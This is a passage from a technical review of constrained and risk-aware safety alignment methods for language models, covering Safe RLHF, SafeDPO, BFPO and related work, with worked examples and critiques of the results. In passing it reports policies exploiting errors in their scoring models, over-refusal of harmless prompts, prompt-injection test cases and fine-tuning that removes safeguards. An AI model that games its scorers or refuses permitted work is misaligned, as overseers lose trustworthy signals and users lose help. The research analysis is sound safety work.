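Here u is the margin in the ordinary DPO loss, the difference between the implied scores of the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The new quantity D(y) measures drift from the reference policy along a response y. It is the sum, over positions in y, of the risk measure applied to log(π_ref(z)/π(z)), where the next token z is drawn from the reference policy. If the risk measure is the plain average, each term in the sum is a KL divergence and the loss is that of TDPO, a token-level version of DPO from 2024.

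For example, suppose the reference policy gives three next tokens probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and training changes them to 62%, 37.5% and 0.5%. The average log-ratio is only 0.07, because the probabilities of the two common tokens have barely changed. CVaR over the worst 5% is 2.30, because the third token has lost nine tenths of its probability. The risk-adjusted loss therefore rises sharply when a rare option nearly disappears, while the KL divergence rises only slightly.

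This example assumes that "worst" means the highest log-ratios. The paper's derivation is unclear on this point because it moves a minus sign inside the risk measure. That step is valid for an average, but for CVaR it swaps one tail for the other. The final loss also sums one value per position, so it no longer includes the compounding of nested risk.

Another problem is that lowering the loss reduces drift along the rejected response but increases it along the preferred one, because of the signs in δ. A second version, Ra-DPO₂, fixes this by treating the preferred response's drift as a constant during each update.

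Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on small models, using GPT-2 Large on film reviews and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data. Ra-DPO generally stayed closer to the reference policy than TDPO and ranked test pairs about as accurately or better. In the one setting they repeated with three random seeds, its accuracy was comparable and more stable.

On AlpacaEval, Ra-DPO₂ had a length-controlled win rate of 55.7%, compared with 52.2% for the matching version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because the paper names GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent but also describes the rates as based on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia assistant. Models this small are unlikely to beat GPT-4 Turbo under a competent judge. The comparison between methods may still hold.

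None of this measures harm. Zhang and colleagues write that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for tasks such as moderating harmful content, because it is meant to stop preference training from damaging abilities the reference model already has. For safety, they suggest adding risk awareness to methods that model harm separately.

### Adding a limit on harm

The same team took up this suggestion in December 2025. In Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, the policy maximises a risk-adjusted estimate of helpfulness, Q_r, while a limit applies to a risk-adjusted estimate of harm, Q_c. If λ is the price of harm that enforces the limit, the best distribution over next tokens is proportional to

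π_ref exp([Q_r − λQ_c]/[(1 + λ)β]).

The exponential of a difference splits into two factors, so training can proceed in two steps. The first trains the reference policy for helpfulness, and the second trains the resulting policy for harmlessness, using it as the new reference. Both steps use losses like Ra-DPO's. The idea of separate steps comes from SACPO, a 2024 method by Wachi and colleagues that uses plain averages.

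The split is exact only if the first step uses a KL penalty of strength (1 + λ)β. The paper's proof treats a policy trained with strength β as equivalent, so the first step moves further towards helpfulness than the optimum requires. The practical variant, RSA(P), departs further from the theory. It uses a fixed, deliberately high weight on harm, then averages the parameters of the helpful model and the safer one. This avoids adjusting the weight during training, but the proof that each update respects the harm limit doesn't cover averaged parameters.

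Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. DeepSeek-R1 judged the answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. RSA combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than SACPO, and both beat the publicly released Safe RLHF models. SACPO is the fairer comparison because it used the same code as RSA and nearly identical settings. The paper shows these results only as plots.

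A test of 83 prompts is hardly enough to establish the paper's conclusion that RSA suppresses rare but severe harms. A model that failed on 1% of such prompts would show no failures in 43% of tests this size.

A second test used R-Judge, a set of multi-turn interactions that a model must classify as safe or unsafe. The table shows the results for cases with injection attacks, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads.

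| Model | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases passed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, before training | 64.0% | 39.7% | 51.9% |
| Ra-DPO (CVaR) | 72.5% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 52.9% |
| RSA (entropic risk) | 91.0% | 30.8% | 60.9% |
| RSA (CVaR) | 81.0% | 49.1% | 65.0% |

The average in the last column is more informative than the F1 score that Zhang and colleagues emphasise, which combines the share of harmful cases flagged with the share of flags that are correct. The published rates fit a test with 200 harmful and 214 harmless cases. On such a test, a model that flagged every case would have an F1 score of 65%, compared with 63% for SACPO and 69% for RSA. Its average would be only 50%. Measured by that average, SACPO gained almost nothing over the starting model, while RSA with CVaR gained 13 percentage points.

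Ra-DPO gained fewer than 3 points, which supports the objection about names. It uses the same risk measures as RSA, but controlling drift did little to help the model recognise harm. Even for RSA, recognising harm in someone else's conversation is a different skill from not causing harm.

### The distribution of harm scores

A limit on average harm has the same weakness as an average win rate, because many harmless responses can offset a few terrible ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which replaces this limit with a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores.

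One policy's harm scores are stochastically smaller than another's if they are no higher at every quantile: at the median, at the 90th percentile and everywhere else. This condition, first-order stochastic dominance, is strict, and many pairs of policies satisfy it in neither direction. RAD therefore uses a total of the improvements over the reference policy,

∫ w(q) max(C_ref(q) − C_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

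where C_ref(q) and C_π(q) are the two policies' harm scores at quantile q, and κ is the required improvement. The weights w(q) determine which parts of the distribution matter. Equal weights correspond to the average. Weighting only the top tenth corresponds to CVaR at α = 0.1, with high scores as the bad outcomes. Other choices increase the weight gradually towards the top. Entropic risk doesn't fit this scheme, because its weights depend on how large the outcomes are as well as on their rank.

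Despite the method's name, the condition doesn't enforce dominance. It is based on the total improvement across the quantiles where the trained policy does better, leaving out those where it does worse. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses score 10 for harm and the rest score 20, while the trained policy's scores are −5 and 60 in the same proportions. With equal weights, the total improvement is 13.5, which meets a requirement of 10 even though the harm score of the worst tenth has tripled. Chittepu and colleagues' bound includes a term for such reversals, and they report that this term typically approaches zero during training. Weighting only the most harmful tenth would rule out this particular example.

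To train the policy, the code samples responses, scores them with the cost model and estimates the quantiles of the scores. A response gets a bonus for each quantile its score falls below. Each bonus depends on how much lowering that quantile would add to the total improvement, and a smoothing technique from optimal transport stabilises this calculation.

Chittepu and colleagues compared RAD with Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5-3B, using the same reward and cost models and three random seeds. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model rated safe, and how responses compared with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

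| Method | Rated safe | HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model before preference training | 55% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, gradual (power) weights | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |

RAD also used a different training algorithm from Safe RLHF, but this seems to have mattered little, because the version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. The gain seems to come from the weight on the tail. The CVaR version reduced the worst harm scores relative to Safe RLHF, but its average harm score was higher and its responses won less often on helpfulness. The version with gradual weights largely avoided the loss of helpfulness.

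The cost model that supplied the training signal also produced the "rated safe" figures, so those figures may partly reflect its errors. HarmBench with a separate judge is a better test, and the advantage is smaller there. The CVaR version's lead of 4 percentage points is well within the variation between seeds. The power weights' lead of 10 points is more convincing.

### Safety that survives later fine-tuning

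Developers often fine-tune a safe model again for some other task, which can undo part of the safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat this as a worst-case problem. They look for a policy π whose reward stays high under every policy Q that later fine-tuning might produce:

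max_π min_Q E_Q[r], with KL(Q ‖ π) at most ρ on average over prompts,

plus the usual KL penalty towards the reference policy. This is the adversary from the definition of entropic risk, except that the reweighted distribution is now another language model. Solving the inner problem and fixing the strength of its KL charge turns the objective into the entropic risk of the reward, computed over the responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. When the adversary can move only a short distance, the objective is approximately

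mean reward − √(2ρ × variance of the reward).

Of two policies with the same average reward, the one with steadier rewards should therefore lose less in fine-tuning.

The algorithm, FRPO, modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Estimates of entropic risk from a small group are too optimistic on average. In the earlier example, R's true value at τ = 10 is 0.288. A sample of four opponents doesn't include the bad one 32% of the time, and the average estimate is 0.41. With a single opponent, the average estimate is 0.60, which is the plain mean, so the risk aversion disappears. FRPO reduces this error with the jackknife, which repeats the calculation with each sample left out in turn. With four opponents, this lowers the average estimate from 0.41 to 0.291.

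In the safety experiments, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The FRPO models kept more of their safety than the GRPO models, and the larger difference was for Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning raised the Mistral model's GSM8K score from 48.7% to 56.2% after FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% after GRPO, so the FRPO version didn't keep more of its safety by learning less.

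The clearest numbers come from an experiment without a safety component. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples and retested it on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark. Before the programming fine-tuning, every version scored between 71.6% and 73.4%.

| Risk level τ | MATH500 after fine-tuning on code |
|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 42.3% |
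| 0.1 | 44.5% |
| 0.25 | 61.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.5% |
| 1 | 63.1% |
| 2 | 53.6% |
| 5 | 59.3% |
| 10 | 54.6% |

FRPO at its best setting kept 22 points more than GRPO, and the two models' programming scores were nearly equal. The scores don't vary smoothly with τ. Each figure averages three fine-tuning runs, which doesn't account for chance differences between the mathematics-trained models. Those differences may explain the dip at τ = 2, but they are unlikely to explain FRPO's overall advantage, which is too large.

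The approximation above implies that the best value of τ is √(2ρ) divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that this formula predicts the best settings, τ = 5 for safety and τ = 0.5 for mathematics, where rewards vary about ten times as much. The formula explains why τ has to change with the scale of the reward. However, the theory defines ρ for complete responses, while they use the divergence per token, which is 100 times smaller for a 100-token response. The formula is therefore better seen as a useful rule of thumb than as a confirmed prediction.

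The guarantee also covers only fine-tuning that stays within the permitted distance. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that most ordinary fine-tuning runs stay within it, and that models that moved further also lost general helpfulness. But someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards may accept that loss.

FRPO applies risk within each prompt, so it does not give extra weight to prompts on which every response is equally bad. It mainly rewards reliability. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then at τ = 0.5, raising the success rate on a problem from 90% to 100% adds about 1.6 times as much to the objective as raising it from 0% to 10%. *RiskPO* (2025) argues that training too long on problems a model already solves makes its answers less varied and leaves fewer chances to learn from difficult problems, and it uses a different risk measure to counteract this. Both methods apply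 risk to training for mathematical reasoning, but FRPO gives more weight than RiskPO to improving on a problem that the model already solves 90% of the time.

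## How do methods with explicit safety constraints work?

Making bad outcomes count for more doesn't stop a large enough gain in helpfulness from outweighing them. A safety constraint sets a limit on harm and lets training pursue helpfulness only within it. The standard problem is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where r is the reward for helpfulness, C is the cost model's harm score and d is the limit.

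### Three promises about harm

Researchers use the term "constraint" for guarantees of very different strength. Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways. A full answer, F, is harmful 20% of the time. A partial answer, P, is less helpful but harmful only 2% of the time.

A 5% limit on average harm lets the model mix the two answers. If it answers F with probability f, its average harm is 0.20f + 0.02(1 − f), which reaches 0.05 at f = 1/6. If F is helpful enough, training will therefore raise f to 1/6, and the model will give the riskier answer one time in six. The limit also applies to the average over prompts, so if one prompt in ten is dangerous and the others can't lead to harm, it allows harmful answers to half of the dangerous prompts.

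A stricter constraint requires that the policy never give a response labelled unsafe. This rules out the harmful 20% of F answers and the harmful 2% of P answers, but does not limit the remaining F answers. The constraint would serve users well if the labels identified every harmful response.

With a strict order of priorities, training minimises harm first and uses helpfulness only to choose between equally safe options. The model then always answers P, however much more helpful F is. If the first step only has to bring average harm below an acceptable level, this method is equivalent to the limit on average harm.

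### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models. They started from the requirement that every response have a cost of zero or less, but found it too hard to enforce and settled for a limit on the average. Their method has three steps:

1. Annotators label and rank responses as in PKU-SafeRLHF, but with 14 categories of harm.
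2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
3. PPO trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, while a separate rule adjusts λ.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on harm. It comes from rewriting the constrained problem as

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ(E[C] − d).

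When average harm is above d, a higher λ makes this expression smaller, so the minimisation raises the price. When harm is below d, the minimisation lowers it. Dai and colleagues update the price with

log λ_new = log λ + ηλ(E[C] − d),

where η is a step size and a moving average of recent costs estimates E[C]. With η = 0.04 and λ = 1, an average cost 5 points above the limit multiplies λ by 1.22, and one 5 points below multiplies it by 0.82.

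For a fixed λ, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r − λC)/β). In the example with F and P, let the cost be the probability of harm, let F's reward be 0.5 higher than P's, and let β = 0.1 with an even reference policy:

| Price λ | Share of F | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 19.9% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 9.2% |
| 3.67 | 16.7% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The Lagrange multiplier on harm rises while harm is above 5%, falls while harm is below 5%, and can settle at about 3.67. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always answer F when the multiplier is below 2.78 and always answer P when it is above. Alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier could then make the policy swing between the two answers, much as self-play can circle an equilibrium.

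Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. These gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also added new annotations, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to draw harmful responses from the current model.

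A better test of the adjustable weight on harm, λ, is the comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and GPT-4 rated even the models trained with moderate weights of 1 and 2 below the Safe RLHF model. In the idealised problem, however, a fixed weight equal to the final λ gives the same policy. The advantage must therefore come from how λ changes during training, or from finding a good weight that the seven trials missed. Finding that weight automatically is still useful, because a developer rarely knows it in advance.

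### Weaknesses of Safe RLHF

The limit applies to an average across responses, so very safe responses can offset dangerous ones. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit from 0 to −3 after the first round, which adds a margin for error but doesn't prevent this.

The policy can also exploit errors in the models that score it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared their method, SafeDPO, with a Safe RLHF model they had trained themselves. They used a publicly released reward model that closely resembles the one used to train Safe RLHF. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 10, Safe RLHF scored 10 and SafeDPO scored 1.3. Safe RLHF lost this lead with other evaluators, including GPT-based judges.

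*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticises the cost model itself. It argues that training can give a safe response a cost above zero merely because annotators compared it with an even safer one. K responses to a prompt have K safety labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the paper claims that the comparisons outweigh the labels. This argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues print, which counts a response's label again in every pair that contains it. The number of label terms therefore grows with the number of comparisons.

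Their evidence that the cost model reacts to keywords is more persuasive. The model classed one response as unsafe although it was a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". But the size of the problem is unclear. In a test of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, the cost model classed only 94 as safe, although human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. Kim and colleagues used a closely related cost model on other prompts, and it classed 91% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Harder prompts or a different threshold might explain the gap.

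Pandit and colleagues train a replacement cost model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. They also replace the moving price with a fixed penalty:

E[r] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0).

The penalty disappears once average harm is within the limit. With the KL term added to the example above, any fixed λ above 3.67 would hold average harm at exactly 5%. In general, if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the excess harm at or below ε. For rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance ε of 0.1, λ = 100 is enough. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment. Despite the word "certifiable", the result concerns average harm as measured by the cost model.

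On 1,172 prompts, human judges gave the new method a 59.5% win rate against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The reported advantage was much larger on 120 jailbreak prompts, with 106 safe answers from the new method and 22 from Safe RLHF, but the new method's own cost model scored those answers, so the human comparison is more reliable.

Researchers still build on the original scheme. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a penalty weight that rises when average cost exceeds the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

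### Guarantees with high probability

Even if average cost is within the limit on the training prompts, it may be above the limit on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts for a final safety test and trains on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit:

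(average cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d.

The factor K depends on the required confidence and the number of samples. After training, the safety test computes an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost in the test is −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of error. The model passes with 4,000 test prompts, because the upper bound on its average cost is about −0.3, but fails with 100, because the bound is then about +0.8.

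If the test's statistical assumptions hold, the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most the chosen error rate. Chittepu and colleagues saw no failures in 30 trials with a 10% error rate. If the true failure rate were 10%, that would happen only about 4% of the time. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with HC-RLHF beat one trained with Safe RLHF by 55 wins to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness.

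The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but attackers have no reason to match that mix. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues use, so its scores, like any Bradley–Terry scores, have no meaningful zero. HC-RLHF can therefore certify that a score is below zero without establishing how often responses are harmful. Training the cost model on safety labels as well would reduce this problem.

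### SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues returned to the stricter requirement that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, a ban on every unsafe response. This version turns out to have a simple solution. If every unsafe response receives a reward of minus infinity, the KL-regularised solution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) for safe responses, and π*(y) = 0 for unsafe ones.

This is the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce if the reference policy could give only safe responses. The proof assumes that the reference policy assigns some minimum probability to safe responses on every prompt, which is a mild assumption because a refusal is nearly always possible.

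Training towards this policy might seem to require a cost model that recognises unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues avoid one by working out how the modified rewards would change the comparisons. A safe response now beats an unsafe one with certainty, so the safety labels settle that comparison. Two safe responses keep their original rewards, so the helpfulness verdict still applies. The code can therefore rewrite the dataset before training:

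- If the more helpful response is safe, it stays the winner.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the code discards the pair.

SafeDPO then applies the ordinary DPO loss to the rewritten pairs, so it needs no reward model either. DPO has no stopping point, which is useful here because the aim is to reduce the probability of an unsafe response to zero.

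To speed this up, Kim and colleagues subtract a margin Δ from u, the implied score gap in the ordinary DPO loss, whenever a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response. The loss for such a pair is then −log σ(u − Δ). They prove that the margin doesn't change the optimal policy, which already gives unsafe responses zero probability. But it keeps the gradient large for much longer during training. With their settings of β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the gradient on a pair falls to half its maximum only after the log-odds have moved by 100. Helpfulness declined at Δ = 50.

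The main experiments used about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and a version of Alpaca built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Separate reward and cost models scored the answers to the test prompts. On the helpfulness scale, the starting model scores 0 and a model trained with DPO for helpfulness alone scores 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill someone in a video game, and 200 harmful ones. GPT-5.1 judged the XSTest answers.

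| Method | Helpfulness | Rated safe | XSTest: harmless prompts refused | XSTest: safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.0 | 38.6% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 1.0 | 76.8% | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 9.0 | 50.5% | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | – | – | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | – | – | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 4.9 | 97.2% | 12.4% | 100% |

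The third row shows that removing bad examples isn't enough. That version learns from the same pairs as SafeDPO except for the swapped ones, and it has no margin. Adding a margin of 10 raised its share of safe responses only to 62.1%, so the swapped pairs account for most of SafeDPO's advantage. DPO on harmlessness labels, a simpler alternative, came fairly close to SafeDPO when given the same margin, reaching 93.9% safe responses and a helpfulness score of 3.4.

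SafeDPO scored perfectly on the harmful prompts, but it also refused 31 of the 250 harmless ones, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. The ideal policy would refuse none of the harmless prompts, since the constraint bans only unsafe responses. But a trained model has to generalise from a limited set of examples, and training that strongly discourages dangerous answers apparently also suppresses harmless answers that resemble them.

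The promise of no unsafe responses doesn't fully hold after training either. The cost model rated 97.2% of SafeDPO's answers safe and GPT-4 rated 100% safe, but human annotators rated 94.3% safe on a subset of the test prompts. Safe RLHF scored 93.2% in the same human test, and the two methods were almost equal on helpfulness, at 49.9% and 49.7%. With only 200 responses per method, the test is too small to show which is better. SafeDPO's clearest advantage is that it achieved these results without a reward model, a cost model or reinforcement learning.

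The starting model had by far the highest human helpfulness rating, 86.8%, although only 43% of its answers were safe. Annotators had instructions to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so complying with a harmful request counted as helpful. Safety training is meant to reduce such compliance, so part of the apparent loss of helpfulness is intended.

### One loss for both labels

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also trains directly on labelled pairs but keeps those with two unsafe responses. It ranks responses in four tiers, from best to worst: safe and helpful, safe but unhelpful, unsafe and unhelpful, and unsafe but helpful. Helpful unsafe responses rank last because detailed instructions for causing harm are worse than vague ones.

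BFPO builds this ranking into a squared loss like IPO's:

(log[π(y_h)/π_ref(y_h)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − [1.5S_h − 0.5S_l − s]/β)².

Here y_h is the more helpful response and y_l the less helpful one. S_h and S_l equal 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and s is a constant. With s = 0.5, the expression in the last square brackets takes four values:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target before dividing by β |
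|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative target means that training should raise the less helpful response relative to the other.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss has the same solution as RLHF with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term. If half of all responses are safe and s = 0.5, the reward is (S − ½)(h + ½), where h is the chance of beating a random response on helpfulness. It runs from 0.75 for the most helpful safe response to −0.75 for the most helpful unsafe one. If s were 0 instead, the most helpful unsafe response would get the same reward as the least helpful safe one.

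The equivalence holds only if a response's safety is unrelated to whether it wins on helpfulness. This assumption is doubtful on dangerous prompts, where the more useful answer is often the more harmful one. The reward also contains no limit on harm, so BFPO is a fixed trade-off, not a constraint. At the β = 0.01 used in training, though, the penalty on unsafe responses is so large that the optimal policy would almost never give one.

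The experiments started from Mistral 7B and used 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for helpfulness and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. They measured helpfulness by AlpacaEval 2 win rate and safety with a classifier that judged whether answers to harmful prompts were harmless.

| Method | Data | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Helpfulness only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO | Safety only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
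| DPO | Both | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO | Both | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with several rewards | Both | 10.8% | 64.9% |
| BFPO | Both | 13.3% | 95.2% |

Changing the loss from DPO's to IPO's raised the share of harmless responses by 50 percentage points without using the four-tier ranking. BFPO added another 5 points at about the same helpfulness. Most of the gain over DPO may therefore come from having a fixed target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning baseline was weak because its general-purpose reward model barely distinguished good responses from bad ones.

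Another experiment used BFPO to repair Zephyr, a chat model already trained with DPO, using 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. BFPO raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8% and helpfulness from 11.0% to 14.4%. With DPO and IPO, the share of harmless answers reached 74.4% and 72.8%. The ranking seems to matter more here, but the same classifier labelled the training responses and scored the test answers, which may favour the method that used its labels most directly.

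### Putting trustworthiness first

In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) present Self-Priority Alignment, a method that aims to put harmlessness or honesty strictly ahead of helpfulness. In principle, a developer would optimise the first goal completely, then improve helpfulness without losing any of that progress. Huang and colleagues consider this infeasible for a large neural network, so they build the priority order into the training pairs.

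The model produces its own training data without human labels:

1. It writes several responses to each prompt and scores each one on both goals.
2. It uses those responses and scores to write a refined response.
3. A filter keeps the prompt only if the refined response scores higher than all the others on both goals. A second filter removes prompts whose scores vary too much.
4. The code forms pairs in which the winner is safer, or equally safe and more helpful.
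5. A loss similar to DPO's, adjusted for response length, trains the model on these pairs.

Two of these choices weaken the strict order. A refined response must win on both goals, so the goals never conflict in a pair that contains one. The loss also weights each pair by the difference between the two responses' total scores. For example, if one response scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and the other scores 5 and 7, the safer response should win. But both totals are 12, so the pair has zero weight and the model learns nothing from it.

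The table shows the average scores out of 10 that GPT-4o gave on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model. Self-Criticism trains a model on its own evaluations. Reward Soups averages the parameters of models trained for different goals. The ratios give the weight on harmlessness first, then on helpfulness.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
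| Self-Criticism | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| Reward Soups, 6:4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Reward Soups, 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Reward Soups, 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-Priority Alignment | 9.90 | 7.14 |

Self-Priority Alignment shares the top harmlessness score and is more helpful than the model it ties with. This lead is uncertain. The Reward Soups scores don't rise steadily with the weight on harmlessness, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. On Mistral 7B Instruct, Self-Priority Alignment raised harmlessness from 8.83 to 9.76 and helpfulness from 7.53 to 8.39.

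Huang and colleagues tested the Llama model on prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset it had not been trained on. Harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. Training with ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs produced higher scores for both harmlessness (9.57) and helpfulness (6.25), so the special weighting may not help outside the training data.

These averages cannot confirm a strict order of priorities, because a model can average 9.90 for harmlessness and still give a few dangerous answers. Huang and colleagues also combine the two scores in a weighted sum to compare methods overall, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset additional harm.

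### Constraints inside a preference game

Few methods appear to combine a limit on harm with a preference game. The general alignment problem in the survey by Cai and colleagues has no harm constraint. The closest published work, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses a different kind of game, in which an attacker model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and a defender model learns to resist them. The two models have separate parameters, partly because a single model playing both roles might learn to refuse to write attacks.

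*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) constrains which policies the players in an attacker–defender game may use. The attacker, for example, must follow a set format and remain able to write harmless prompts. The paper's theorem shows that, at equilibrium, the defender answers safely whatever a permitted attacker writes, but it doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium.

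A limit on average harm would fit the theory of the preference game. Any mixture of two policies that meet the limit also meets it, so the minimax theorem still applies as long as at least one such policy exists. Some permitted policy would then win at least half the time against every other permitted policy. A policy that exceeded the limit could still beat it more than half the time, because annotators sometimes prefer the harmful answer. Training would also be harder to stabilise, since the weight of the penalty for harm would be changing at the same time as the policy and its opponent.

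## How is performance across subgroups measured and protected?

A model can keep its average harm within a limit and still fail badly on certain requests or serve certain people poorly. To find such failures, developers divide the test data into subgroups and measure the model's performance on each. Some training methods also give more weight to the subgroups where the model does worst.

### Strata of prompts and groups of people

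A stratum is a set of prompts that share some feature. Horwitz and colleagues use four, built with the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF:

- **Random:** a uniform sample of prompts
- **Conflict:** prompts where the preference label and the safety label favour different responses
- **Severity 3:** prompts with severe safety violations
- **Low severity:** prompts with minor ones

They also break some results down by harm category, such as privacy violation or human trafficking. In PKU-SafeRLHF the severity labels describe responses, so a prompt counts as severe only because some model gave it a severely harmful answer. If that model had refused, the prompt might belong to a different stratum.

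Measuring performance across groups of people requires data that labels annotators or survey respondents by group. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides opinion data by recorded attributes such as age, education or personality, and trains a separate model on each group's answers. It also finds that when several language models compete for attention on social media, all of them may ignore the same group, which testing one model at a time would not reveal.

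Improving performance on one subset of prompts can worsen it on another only because a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. But groups of people can want different answers to the same prompt, and then an answer that suits one group disappoints the other, however capable the model is.

### When labels are wrong or missing

Labelling errors distort results most in small strata. Suppose 5% of prompts are truly severe, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also marks 5% of all other prompts as severe. More than half of the prompts it marks as severe are then mislabelled. A model that wins 30% of comparisons on truly severe prompts and 75% on the rest would appear to win 53% on severe prompts.

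*DACE* (2026) presents a method for training a model against an adaptive attacker. The method uses twelve of the fourteen harm categories in Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta. It leaves out sexual content because the classifier wrongly flagged harmless prompts in that category far more often than in others, so the training signal would have been mostly noise. It leaves out misuse of code tools because the model in the experiment could only write text.

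If nobody recorded who the annotators were, a developer can cluster them by how similar their choices are, but must choose the number of clusters, and the clusters may not match any group whose treatment matters. CVaR over prompts needs no group labels because it picks out the prompts the model handles worst. But it doesn't show what those prompts have in common, so it gives less guidance on how to fix the problem.

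### How the mix of prompts changes the ranking

Even with perfect labels, an average depends on how common each stratum is. Consider two models tested on four strata:

| Stratum | Share of prompts | Model A wins | Model B wins | Alternative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 80% | 70% | 30% |
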